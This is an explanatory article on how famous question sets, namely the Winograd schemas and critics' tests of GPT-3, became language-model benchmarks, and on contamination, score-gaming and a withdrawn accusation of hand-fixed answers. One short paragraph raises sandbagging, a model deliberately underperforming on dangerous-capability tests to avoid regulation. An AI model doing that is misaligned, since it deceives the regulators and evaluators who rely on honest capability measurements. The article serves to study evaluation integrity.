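# Famous hand-written question sets as benchmarks for language models, and the risk of rigging

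## How a list of questions becomes a standard test, and how it can be rigged

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. The word comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a fixed point for measuring height. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the tasks are mostly questions with known answers, and the score is the percentage the model gets right. MMLU, one of the best known, has thousands of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects. Companies quote such scores when they release a model. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act also uses benchmarks to help determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

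Some questions used to test language models begin casually, when a prominent scientist or critic writes a few, tries them on a model and publishes the answers. Knuth (2023), a computer scientist, thought up twenty questions for ChatGPT while cycling home and later put them online with the answers. Readers may then try the same questions on later models. If enough of them do, the list starts to serve as a standard test, and developers have a reason to make their models good at exactly those questions.

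### Where a model's answers come from

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, general training, software adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next word across an enormous collection of text, much of it copied automatically ("crawled") from the web. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it but doesn't quite answer questions. The second stage, fine-tuning, is further training on chosen examples or on human judgements of the model's answers. Fine-tuning can be a small project. OpenAI says a team of about 40 contractors labelled the data for InstructGPT, a fine-tuned successor to GPT-3.

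Test questions can enter at either stage. Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close paraphrases in a model's training data, whether or not anyone intended it. Gaming is raising a test score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. Rigging is deliberate gaming by a developer or by someone who controls the test. A company whose crawler happens to copy a page of test answers has a contaminated model, but it has not rigged the test. It has rigged the test if it pays people to write model answers to those questions, trains on them and then advertises the score as a sign of general ability.

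### Anecdotes, informal tests and canonical benchmarks

Knuth's questions were an anecdote when they went online, with one person, one model, one set of answers and no scoring rule beyond the author's own comments. Questions become an informal test when somebody gives the same prompt to model after model and compares the results, usually by eye. The programmer Simon Willison does this with a request for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. A test becomes a canonical benchmark when developers and outsiders routinely report results on it and cite it as a common yardstick. *Bringing the People Back In* (2020), an essay on machine-learning datasets, describes how a better score on the accepted dataset then comes to be treated as progress in the whole subfield.

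No authority decides which question sets become standard tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the common datasets "semi-standardized", which seems about right. Eriksson and colleagues trace the process to citation habits. A benchmark often appears together with a new model, and if the model becomes popular, the benchmark spreads with it, even if its makers never meant it as a standard. A standard can also start by chance. One of their examples is the Lena image, a photograph from the centrefold of a 1972 issue of *Playboy*, which became a standard test picture in computer vision because somebody happened to walk in with the magazine.

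Nor does the status last. Saturation is the point at which top models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, reached it within a year of its launch, according to Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*

### The argument from prestige to rigging

The worry about famous question lists is an argument with several steps, and it helps to write them down separately.

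1. A famous author's questions draw attention.
2. Attention leads other people to reuse the questions on new models.
3. Reuse makes a good answer worth publicity, and so worth money, to a developer.
4. A small, fixed, public set of questions is cheap to learn.
5. Therefore the score on those questions stops measuring ability.

As written, the conclusion does not follow. The steps give developers a motive and a means, but people with both often do nothing, so the argument also needs the premise that some developers act on the motive. The same inflated score can also arise without a motive, in which case no one is at fault. People copy, quote and discuss famous questions on many web pages, crawlers collect the pages, and the model learns the answers without anyone having decided that it should.

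In March 2022, *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* alleged that OpenAI's contractors were correcting the model's answers by hand. A few months later Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, suggested in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that developers might have added published failures to their training data. He said outsiders could not tell because companies keep the data secret. Marcus had written many of the questions at issue with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. By 2025 commenters on programming forums were claiming that the big companies would train their models to pass any test discussed in public, however small. Their usual example was counting the letter r in "strawberry", but another user in the same discussion reported that GPT-4o, then a current OpenAI model, still got it wrong.

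Every premise is empirical, and each could fail separately.

Most question sets never become standard. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) counted the papers that used each dataset to test language systems. Among datasets with first results in 2018, the top 22% accounted for as many papers as all the rest. A famous author may improve a question set's odds of being reused. Eriksson and colleagues report a finding that fits this premise, that the dominant benchmarks come from a handful of elite institutions. But elite institutions also have the staff and money to build large datasets, so we can't tell from this finding whether prestige or resources explain their dominance. At least one outsider has reused a famous author's questions directly, running fifteen of Gary Marcus's problems on a newer model and reporting the results in *GPT-4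 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*. A famous author's list that nobody reran, or that people reran only as a curiosity, would count against the premise.

The claim that a widely reused test comes to affect money has better support, at least for canonical benchmarks. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, argue that a high place on a leaderboard now affects investment and procurement as well as academic reputation. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test. That spending suggests how much a score can be worth, though it is not a sign of cheating. Reiter (2025), in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, concludes that companies have a strong incentive to show good performance and little to worry about from academics who question it. All of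 this evidence concerns tests that buyers and investors already watch. Showing that a celebrity's list of twenty questions also affects money would require separate evidence, such as a company mentioning the list in an announcement. If no company mentions it and no customer asks about it, there is little to gain by rigging it.

Researchers can test whether a small public question set is easy to learn by training a model on the questions and checking whether its score changes. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) includes such a test, using copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One copy was trained on 15,000 ordinary worked examples. Another was trained on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three repetitions of six complete benchmarks, 13,735 examples in all, and its average score on those benchmarks was 10.8 percentage points higher. Three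 repetitions of a twenty-question list would add only sixty examples, so a small public set does seem to take little training to learn.

Whether developers act on the motive is much harder to establish, because the evidence is in private training data. Willison (2025) makes a serious argument in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* that they would not dare, because a company that trained for that one drawing would be caught as soon as anyone asked for a different animal on a different vehicle. This deters companies only if somebody does ask, and if the training was narrow enough that the model draws other animals and vehicles noticeably worse.

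The conclusion is a version of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It too can be false of a particular model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaked test items in four public base models and recomputed their scores with every leaked item marked wrong. For one model, 96% of the problems in a programming benchmark had leaked, and it fell from first place to last. Two others lost less than two points on average. Their scores hardly depended on the public test files, although they had been through general training in the same years, with the same files on the web.

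### How a score can rise without the ability

The most innocent way for test questions to enter training data is accidental crawling, which can pick up the test file itself or pages about it. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, list blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups among the sources, and add that paraphrases get past filters that look for matching strings of words. For a famous short list, the write-ups are probably the larger danger, since they tend to explain the right answer and why an earlier model missed it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes contamination as likely even when developers act in good faith, and OpenAI found one large benchmark, BIG-Bench, so compromised that it could not use it. Accidental contamination is not cheating, but a company that suspects it, does not check and publishes the score anyway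 is harder to defend.

Test questions can also enter training data through logged prompts, which is harder to see. To test a model that runs on a company's servers, the tester has to send it the questions. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, pointed out that most such companies reserved the right to train on what users sent, so a secret question could stop being secret after one use. OpenAI had by then promised to exclude certain requests sent through its programming interface, but this did not cover conversations typed into ChatGPT. Truong and colleagues compare this with the SAT, the American college entrance test. A student remembers a few questions at most, while the operator of a model can keep a copy of every one. Training on logs is not dishonest in itself, especially where users have agreed to it, and the operator may not know that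 a given message belongs to a test.

A developer who deliberately trains a model on the test questions, or on reworded copies of them, is being dishonest if they then present the score as a measure of ability. Training a model to correct a published failure is an ordinary repair. If a critic shows that a model gives dangerous medical advice, most people would want the company to train it to answer that question properly. The repair becomes rigging when the company, or a friendly reviewer who knows about it, offers the new answer as proof that the model now understands medicine.

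A developer can also train a model on data that resembles the test without containing it, for example by having another model write thousands of questions in the style of a benchmark. This is known in the industry as "benchmaxxing", and developers who do it can truthfully say that no test question entered the training data. In *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues compared the practice with direct training on the test under controlled conditions and found that the imitation questions could inflate scores just as much. When they rewrote a set of school mathematics problems, changing the story but keeping the structure of each solution, the models trained on imitation questions did substantially worse. So a score can mislead even when a developer follows the rule that most would accept, never to train on the test itself.

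People disagree most about training a model on a whole type of task. A company might give its model a lot of practice at multiple-choice questions, or at drawing in code, because it knows that evaluators use such tasks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that this "is not a malpractice", but that it distorts comparisons, since a model with more practice can beat an equally able one with less. Whether the practice is a problem depends largely on what the test is for. Practice at drawing improves a model for users who want drawings, but it makes drawing a weaker test of general reasoning. The same thing can happen more slowly without any special training data. *Measuring what Matters* describes how researchers who keep choosing whichever technique raises a popular benchmark's score end up, over the years, with techniques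 fitted to that benchmark.

A model can also look up answers if its harness (the code that prompts it, gives it tools and collects its answers) lets it search the web. Reiter observes that search makes even a question written after the end of training unsafe, because the model may find the published solution during the test. An evaluator may leave search on by mistake, but one who knows that the answers are online and reports the result as unaided reasoning misleads the reader.

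Selective reporting can raise a published score without any change to the model. Small differences in wording or format can shift a score, so a developer can try several versions and publish the best result. Eriksson and colleagues cite a detailed study of 24 leading language-model benchmarks, which found that only four of the benchmarks supplied the scripts needed to repeat the results. Hiding the bad runs is dishonest, but every company chooses which benchmarks to include in an announcement, and there is no agreed rule for how to choose them.

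Outsiders can report selectively without meaning to. When the blogger Scott Alexander retried some of the questions that GPT-3 had failed, Davis objected that retesting only the failures can show improvement but never decline. For example, a model that guesses at random, with an even chance of getting each of twenty questions right, will miss about ten. On a retest of those ten, it will get about five right, so half of its failures will seem to have gone away even though the model has not changed.

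Developers have reason to raise their models' scores on famous critics' questions, but on some other tests they have reason to lower them. If a high score on a test of dangerous abilities would bring regulation, a company could gain from a model that underperforms on purpose, a practice known as sandbagging.

### Twenty questions, ten right

Short lists are easy to rig because chance has a large effect on their scores. Suppose a model gets 10 questions right on a list of 20, a score of 50%. If the 20 are treated as a random sample of all the similar questions the author might have asked, the standard error of the score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 0.112. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 22 percentage points either way, so the model's real success rate on such questions could plausibly be anything from 28% to 72%.

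Suppose the developer now trains the model on four of the ten questions it missed, until it has memorised the answers. It gets 14 right and scores 70%, but it is no better at other questions of the same kind. The new score lies inside the old margin of error, so a reader cannot tell from the two scores whether the model improved, scored higher by chance or memorised four answers. Comparing the two runs question by question helps a little. Four answers went from wrong to right and none went the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, four changes would all go the same way one time in eight. That probability falls below the customary one in twenty only when there are at least six changes, all in the same direction.

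A long benchmark is much harder to rig by memorising answers. On 1,000 questions, the same four answers add 0.4 percentage points, and gaining 20 points would take 200.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) objects to the usual formula for error bars, which relies on the central limit theorem and assumes a large number of independent questions. For small sets, it recommends Bayesian intervals, among other methods. The choice makes little difference for a score of 10 out of 20. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely gives a range of roughly 30% to 70%. For 20 out of 20, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, while the Bayesian interval still extends down to about 84%. The usual formula would therefore show no uncertainty in the score of a model that had memorised the whole list. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found error bars "noticeably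 absent" from question-and-answer tests.

Both methods also make a celebrity's list look more reliable than it is, because they assume the questions were drawn at random. Authors choose their questions deliberately, and a critic picks ones that look likely to make the model fail.

### Held-out sets, canary strings and sibling questions

A held-out set is a group of test questions kept from the public and from developers, often alongside a public set for practice. This approach is hard to use with a famous list, because the list became famous by being published.

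A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that test makers put in a test's files. Developers can filter any document containing it out of their training data, and others can check whether they did by testing if a model reproduces the string. The string doesn't help with a blog post that quotes the questions without it.

Sibling questions are new questions of the same kind and difficulty as the originals. If a model does well on the originals and badly on the siblings, its score does not carry over to similar questions. Anyone can run this comparison without seeing the training data, as one tester did in July 2026 with 48 pairings of animal and vehicle on seven models. Willison (2026) described that test with approval. However, whoever writes the siblings has to judge that they are no harder than the originals, and with only a few siblings the 22-point margin applies again.

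## The Winograd schemas, pronoun puzzles that became a standard test

The Winograd Schema Challenge is a set of short pronoun puzzles that come in pairs with opposite answers. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed it in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test, which a machine passes if people who chat with it by text can't tell it from a human. Ernest Davis of New York University wrote most of the puzzles. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern objected that the Turing test rewards deception. A program has to invent a false identity to pass, and conversations in Turing-style contests tended to turn into jokes and evasions, so two judges could disagree about the same transcript. They wanted questions that any English-speaking adult could answer at once and that didn't need an expert to mark.

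### One puzzle worked through

The best-known puzzle begins "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The reader has to say what is too big, and the answer is the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", the answer becomes the suitcase. People work this out by knowing that an object won't fit in a container if the object is too big or the container is too small.

The two versions have the same nouns in the same order and the same grammar. A program that always picks the first noun, or always the nearest one, gets one version right and the other wrong. The examiner chooses one version of each pair at random, so any rule that ignores the changed word scores 50% on average.

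"The Winograd Schema Challenge" rejects puzzles in which the changed word gives away the answer by itself. In one, women stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic". Only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a program could answer without reading the rest of the sentence. In another, a racecar zoomed past a school bus because it was going so "fast" or "slow". "Racecar" and "fast" appear together so often that counting words in a large body of text would probably be enough to answer it. Counting should not help with the trophy puzzle, since trophies and suitcases can both be big or small.

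Levesque and colleagues called such puzzles "Google-proof", meaning that searching a vast amount of text would be little help to a program. They added, in brackets, that this assumed nobody had posted the answers on the web. In the same paper, they printed more than thirty puzzles with their answers and gave the web address of a collection of over a hundred. They intended the real test to use a hidden set. They also expected a successful program to store facts about space, time and emotions and to reason with them, though they acknowledged that statistical methods might work better.

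### From a summer's work to a standard test

Levesque's first paper contained eighteen puzzles. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Davis wrote most of the rest of the early collection in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day and producing about three puzzles an hour. The work was slow because both versions of each puzzle had to sound natural, and many promising sentences had no usable second version. The collection eventually reached 150 puzzles, or 285 sentences in its stricter format. Many researchers report results on only the first 273 sentences, known as WSC273, to stay comparable with older work.

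The only public contest took place in July 2016 at IJCAI, an international AI conference, with a $25,000 prize from the software company Nuance. The organisers planned precautions against leaks. *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz, describes a monitored internet connection limited to a few sites, and a plan to rerun any prize-winning program that had gone online, at a later time unknown to its makers. The entrants had not seen the contest questions before.

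No program came near the prize. In *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report on six programs from four teams. The first round had 60 pronoun problems, mostly taken from existing books because finding such problems is easier than writing schemas. Programs needed 90% to reach the second round, but the best score was 58%, or 35 problems, even after the organisers corrected a punctuation fault in the input files. Someone tossing a coin on 60 two-way questions would get 35 or more right about one time in eight. The second round, which would have used real Winograd schemas, never took place, and Nuance later withdrew its prize.

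Kocijan and colleagues report that most of the other entrants had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the published examples, and that these programs did no better than chance on new questions. Scores on the published puzzles would have made them look much better than they were.

The puzzles became a standard benchmark two years later, when they entered GLUE, a suite of nine language tasks with a public leaderboard and a single average score. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) turned each puzzle into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the trophy sentence implies that the suitcase is too big. The creators of the original puzzles privately supplied new test items based on fiction books. A harder successor, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), kept only two of GLUE's tasks, including the Winograd one. By then the developers of several influential models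 were using GLUE to show off their results.

The authors' standing helped the puzzles spread at first. Levesque made the challenge the subject of a lecture accepting a major research award, and the *New York Times* and *Technology Review* covered it. GLUE's creators said they chose existing datasets because researchers had already "implicitly agreed" that these were challenging and interesting. Davis worked at the same university as several of them, which may have made it easier for them to get unpublished puzzles, though this is only a guess.

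There is better evidence that the schemas were chosen for convenience. For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues required tasks that a computer could score, that most college-educated English speakers could solve and that came with public training data. They preferred tasks with private test answers. Winograd puzzles met all of these conditions, while open-ended questions from an equally famous author would have failed the first. The human score was also roughly known. In *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz found that 21 people gave the intended answer 91% of the time on a mixture of schemas and other pronoun problems.

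Researchers' later choices also suggest that they used the puzzles for convenience. When a much larger set called WinoGrande appeared in 2019, most new papers tested only on that, even though Kocijan and colleagues consider the smaller sets better made. Researchers loyal to the famous authors would have kept using the original puzzles. They probably noticed the puzzles because of the authors' standing, but added them to test suites because their form was convenient.

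### How the test fell

The programs that beat the test were language models, which did not explicitly store facts about containers. In a common version of the method, a researcher replaces the pronoun with each candidate and checks which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Kocijan and colleagues collected the scores on the 273 sentences.

| Year | System | Extra training on pronoun problems | Score |
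|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rule-based program that hunts for relevant knowledge | No | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Custom-built language model | No | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | No | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT (Google) | Yes | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa (Facebook) | Yes, on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | No | 88.3% |

In one study, people scored about 92% on roughly half of these sentences. Another study reported 86.5% on the whole set but didn't describe its method. By either figure, the best models were roughly as accurate as people by the end of 2019.

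Language models beat GLUE's version of the test even faster. According to *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), no system on the leaderboard in May 2019 had outscored the strategy of always answering "no", which is correct for 65% of the test items. Several research teams had suggested that the task itself was flawed. A month later a system scored 89%, partly by turning the yes-or-no questions back into a choice between two nouns, which made them much easier for the models.

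The GLUE result is good evidence against the simplest kind of rigging. The test answers were private, so a model could not have reached 89% by memorising the published puzzles. Developers had instead trained their models on large numbers of similar puzzles, and said so. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later called this practice training on the test task. Levesque and colleagues had declined to supply training examples. The retrospective calls it pointless to train a program on Winograd schemas specifically, since the puzzles were meant to check programs that were claimed to understand pronouns in general.

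In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis by email that "very smart engineering types are going to be motivated to seek clever tricks". The language researcher Ed Hovy had told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge with the right resources. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when his team got the 72.5% in May 2019.

In 2018, Trichelair and colleagues found that simple word associations, which the schemas were supposed to exclude, could solve 37 of the 273 sentences, or 13.6%. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the narrator has to get "it" repaired. The association gives the answer because people repair roofs often and hardly ever repair trees. But these sentences can't explain a score of 90%, since a program that got all 37 right and guessed on the other 236 would average about 57%.

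Subtler associations could matter more, and WinoGrande was an attempt to remove them. Sakaguchi and colleagues paid crowd workers to write about 44,000 sentences. They then trained simple classifiers on a language model's numerical representation of each sentence and discarded the sentences that most of the classifiers got right, which left 12,282. RoBERTa, which had scored 90.1% on the original puzzles, scored 79.1% on these, while people scored 94%. By 2021, less than two years after WinoGrande's release, the best system scored 91%. WinoGrande was also less carefully constructed than the original set. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the filtered sentences had no twin and so lacked the safeguard against one-sided rules. Other sentences stated their own answer or were hard for anyone to follow.

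In a 2021 study quoted in the retrospective, Elazar and colleagues attributed the apparent progress to lenient scoring, leftover associations, and knowledge and reasoning that models had picked up from large sets of training data. When they corrected for these, scores dropped significantly. They studied models with extra training on labelled examples, so their results may not apply to GPT-3, which had no such training for this task.

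The retrospective concludes that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but failed as a test of commonsense reasoning. The challenge's designers had assumed that because people use common sense to work out a pronoun, a machine would have to do the same. They considered asking for explanations as well as answers, but dropped the idea because nobody knew how to grade them. Later researchers built sets of right and wrong explanations for the puzzles, and found that models often could not pick the right explanation even when they had chosen the right noun.

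Davis and Morgenstern were admitting that their own test had failed, which makes that part of the verdict more credible. The claim that the winning models lacked common sense calls for more caution, because Davis and Marcus were already critics of language models and had been writing new questions to expose GPT-3's mistakes. The verdict also dates from 2022, so it is weak evidence about models released since.

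### What GPT-3 had already read

The puzzles had been on the web for about ten years by the time OpenAI trained GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, reports that OpenAI's researchers tried to delete test questions from the training data but later found that a bug had left some in. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so they measured the overlap instead. They searched the training text for runs of words that also occurred in a test item, using nine-word runs for Winograd. They labeled items with any match "dirty" and the rest "clean", then compared GPT-3's scores on the two groups.

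The paper's main text gives the flagged share of Winograd items as 45%, but a table in its appendix gives 164 out of 273, which is 60%. The researchers checked by hand and confirmed that 132 of the schemas were in the training data, though in a different format from the test. In this comparison, GPT-3 scored 88.6% on the full set and 86.2% on the clean items. The researchers marked their Winograd results with an asterisk.

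A large overlap is weak evidence of rigging, because it mostly reflects how public the puzzles were. Writers had cited the trophy sentence hundreds of times, so a crawler could easily have picked it up by accident. The search may also overstate what the model saw, because it covered the whole training corpus, while OpenAI used only 40% of its filtered web crawl in training.

The small change in score is the more useful figure. A model that had only memorised the answers would fall to about 50% on puzzles it had not seen, but GPT-3 got 94 of the 109 clean items right. It scored four points higher on the dirty items, but with groups this small, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about eight points either way. On SuperGLUE's version of the task, it scored lower on the dirty items (73.8%) than on the clean ones (79.0%).

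This is weak evidence of cheating, but it doesn't prove that the leak had no effect. The same margin is consistent with a benefit of up to about twelve points on the dirty items. The clean items might also be easier, which would hide the effect of memorisation. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that possibility but thought it unlikely, partly because smaller models, which memorise less, showed similar shifts across the benchmarks. The search would also have missed paraphrases.

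WinoGrande offers a rough check, since the search found no matches for any of the 1,267 items used. GPT-3 scored 77.7% on it, eleven points below its score on the original puzzles. RoBERTa's score also fell by eleven points between the two sets, which suggests that the drop reflects WinoGrande's greater difficulty rather than leaked answers to the original puzzles. The comparison isn't conclusive, because RoBERTa had also learned from web text and could have seen leaked answers too.

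GPT-3's results on GLUE's yes-or-no version are also evidence against simple recall. *Task Contamination* (2023) tested several OpenAI models on it after giving them a few worked examples. The original GPT-3 scored 57.7%, barely above the 56.3% it would have got by always giving the more common answer. So having read many of the puzzles did not help it much when the question was in a different form. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later model, scored 85.9%, but the score alone doesn't show whether it reasoned better or had more practice at such tasks.

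Google's model, like OpenAI's, had this kind of overlap. In *GLaM* (2021), Google's researchers reported matches for 70 of 104 Winograd validation items. Kocijan and colleagues do not accuse any developer of secretly training on the answers, and the record gives little reason to suspect it. Training openly on similar puzzles was enough to raise the scores.

Researchers have treated the challenge as beaten for several years. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) states that it "has been defeated" and attributes this to weaknesses that a system can exploit without human-level intelligence. Models from 2019 and 2020 already scored close to people on it, so it can't separate the leading models of 2026. The format has remained useful, and researchers have adapted it to check for gender bias, for example by testing whether a translation program treats a doctor as a man when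 the sentence makes clear that she is a woman.

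## Critics' questions to GPT-3 and the charge that answers were fixed by hand

The critics who tested GPT-3 after OpenAI introduced it in 2020 worked more casually than the designers of the Winograd schemas. They typed in everyday situations or absurd questions, published the answers, and argued that a program that gave such answers understood nothing. Their questions never became a standard benchmark, but they led to an unusually specific accusation of rigging, which the accuser withdrew within weeks.

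### The questions

Marcus and Davis printed six of GPT-3's failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (*MIT Technology Review*, 2020). In one story, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is wider than the doorway it has to go through, and GPT-3 proposed cutting the door in half with a table saw. Marcus and Davis thought the model wrote of death because sentences about a thirsty drinker who can't smell anything often end that way, and that it had learned which words go together without learning anything about juice.

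OpenAI had not given Davis and Marcus access to GPT-3, so a colleague who had it ran the tests. The six failures in the magazine article came from a set of 157 tests, all of which they put online in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). The tests covered about 80 stories, most of them run at two settings. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. GPT-3 passed about as often as it failed, which readers of the magazine article alone would not have guessed.

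Gary Smith, an emeritus professor of economics at Pomona College, preferred questions that anyone can answer from physical experience. In January 2022 he reported asking GPT-3 four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. Two of the answers were yes, one of them on the grounds that "the spiral stairs curve outwards". One was no, which is correct, and one was that it depended, followed by a question about whether he had a TV.

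Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who had warned Davis about clever tricks, and his colleague David Bender asked GPT-3 questions with absurd premises. In June 2022 they reported in *The Economist* that when they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, GPT-3 gave a time. They concluded that a "mind-boggling hollowness" lay beneath its flashy surface. The Channel question was less absurd than they intended, since a Sudanese refugee had walked nearly the whole length of the rail tunnel in 2015.

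The software engineer Kevin Lacker had tried the same approach two years earlier in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020). According to GPT-3's answers, the sun has one eye, there are three bonks in a quoit, and it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen.

### A prompt that allowed the model to object

Lacker began each session with five ordinary trivia questions and their answers, the default prompt that OpenAI suggested. GPT-3 was a base model, so after five straight answers the most likely continuation was another straight answer. Lacker warned that a different prompt could change the results drastically.

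Nick Cammarata of OpenAI soon showed that GPT-3 could reject nonsense questions when prompted to. He added an instruction to answer normal questions and reply "yo be real" to nonsense, with two examples. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* tried a longer version of this prompt on new questions. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions, missing one that asked for the volume of a square, and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Lacker had therefore shown only that GPT-3 did not object to nonsense when the prompt gave it no reason to, not that it was unable to.

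Some of the rejections were superficial, though. GPT-3 rejected a question about how a computer hard drive works until the tester noticed that every "how" question in the prompt was nonsense and added two sensible ones. It also rejected "How do you spackle a wall?", apparently because the prompt contained "How do you sporkle a morgle?"

A user of the forum LessWrong tried a similar prompt in reply to Hofstadter and Bender. Davis (2022) suspected that the model was rejecting unusual questions rather than meaningless ones. He allowed "I don't know" as a third kind of answer and tried some odd but meaningful questions. GPT-3 answered "Yo be real" when asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, and "I don't know" when asked whether Charlemagne ever smoked tobacco. Davis judged that it told the categories apart better than chance but not reliably, and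 noted that his sample was very small.

The prompt also makes the task easier by raising the probability the model gives to nonsense before it processes the question. Suppose that this probability is normally 1 in 10,000, because nonsense is rare in ordinary text. To reach 80% for a particular question, the model needs evidence that is about 40,000 times more likely if the question is nonsense than if it is sensible. If the prompt raises the starting probability to one in three, evidence that is only eight times more likely is enough. Someone who knows what a channel is has the stronger kind of evidence. A model with a rough sense of which words belong together might have only the weaker kind. GPT-3's answers with the prompt refuted the claim that it had no ability to recognise nonsense, but Hofstadter and Bender could still say that a person would not have needed the hint.

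Marcus and Davis anticipated this sort of defence in 2020. They found that GPT-3 got the juice question right if they turned it into a multiple-choice item with a long introduction about dangerous mixtures, but they objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. That is a good argument against relying on the model for advice, but a weaker one for concluding that it lacked the knowledge, since a right answer under any fair wording must draw on something the model learned.

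### The accusation of March 2022

Smith made his charge in Mind Matters' *The AI Illusion* (2022). A student had sent him OpenAI's description of its model, which mentioned a team of about 40 contractors who had labelled training data. Smith inferred that the contractors were cleaning up GPT-3's answers by hand. To check, he re-asked questions that he and others had published.

On 18 March GPT-3 twice answered Smith, in the same words, that it would not recommend walking downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. For the table that was wider than the doorway, it sensibly suggested serving dinner in the dining room. Smith then made up some new questions, told one of his sons that the labellers would probably fix the bad answers soon, and asked again the next day.

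| Smith's question | Answer on 18 March | Answer on 19 March |
|---|---|---|
| Is a banana or an angry cat easier to catch? | The banana, because it is smaller | The banana, because the cat is more agile |
| Is a box or an angry cat easier to catch? | The box, because it is larger | The box, because it doesn't move |
| Does sour milk improve grape juice? | Not sure | No |
| Should a quarterback lie down before throwing? | No easy answer | No |
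| Can random numbers predict presidential elections? | No definitive answer | No |
| Should a teacher use random numbers for grades? | No definitive answer | No |
| Should I start a campfire with a match or a bat? | It depends | A match |

Smith also asked a similar question, whether a box or a match was better for starting a fire, and on 19 March GPT-3 still replied that there was no definitive answer. He took this as confirmation that someone had written in the answer to the campfire question. Asking a similar question was a sound idea, but he tried only one, and GPT-3's answers varied.

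Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, publicised the claim on his blog, under a headline about an army of humans fixing bad answers. Katyanna Quach, a reporter for *The Register*, then asked OpenAI about it. A spokesperson replied that "OpenAI does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers." Smith said he had been mistaken, though he was still puzzled that repeated evasive answers could give way to repeated sensible ones overnight. Gelman changed his headline and added a correction.

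In April, after the retraction, Mind Matters' *AI Companies Are Massively Faking the Loophole in the Turing Test* (2022) again suggested that a person was answering. It cited as a clue OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, the model the contractors had worked on, a few weeks after Smith's January article. But according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), customers had been testing InstructGPT models for more than a year by then, so Smith's article can't have prompted their development.

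### What the contractors did

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on InstructGPT, describes how the contractors produced training data. They worked with prompts that they had written themselves or that customers had submitted. For some prompts they wrote the answer a good assistant would give, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations. The model then produced several answers to a prompt, and the contractors ranked them from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings and used its predictions as a reward signal to train the first model further.

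The model answered users' questions without human intervention. Once training was over, it would have kept producing the same kind of answers without the contractors. OpenAI's web interface, the Playground, could also display the probability of each word the model produced. A company that secretly had people typing the replies would have had to fake those numbers too.

Smith published his first set of answers on 3 January 2022. On 27 January, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its customers, as Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reported at the time. The improvement Smith saw in March on his January questions therefore came from using a different model. OpenAI had announced the change, but someone using the same web page as before could easily have missed it.

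### Why an answer can improve overnight

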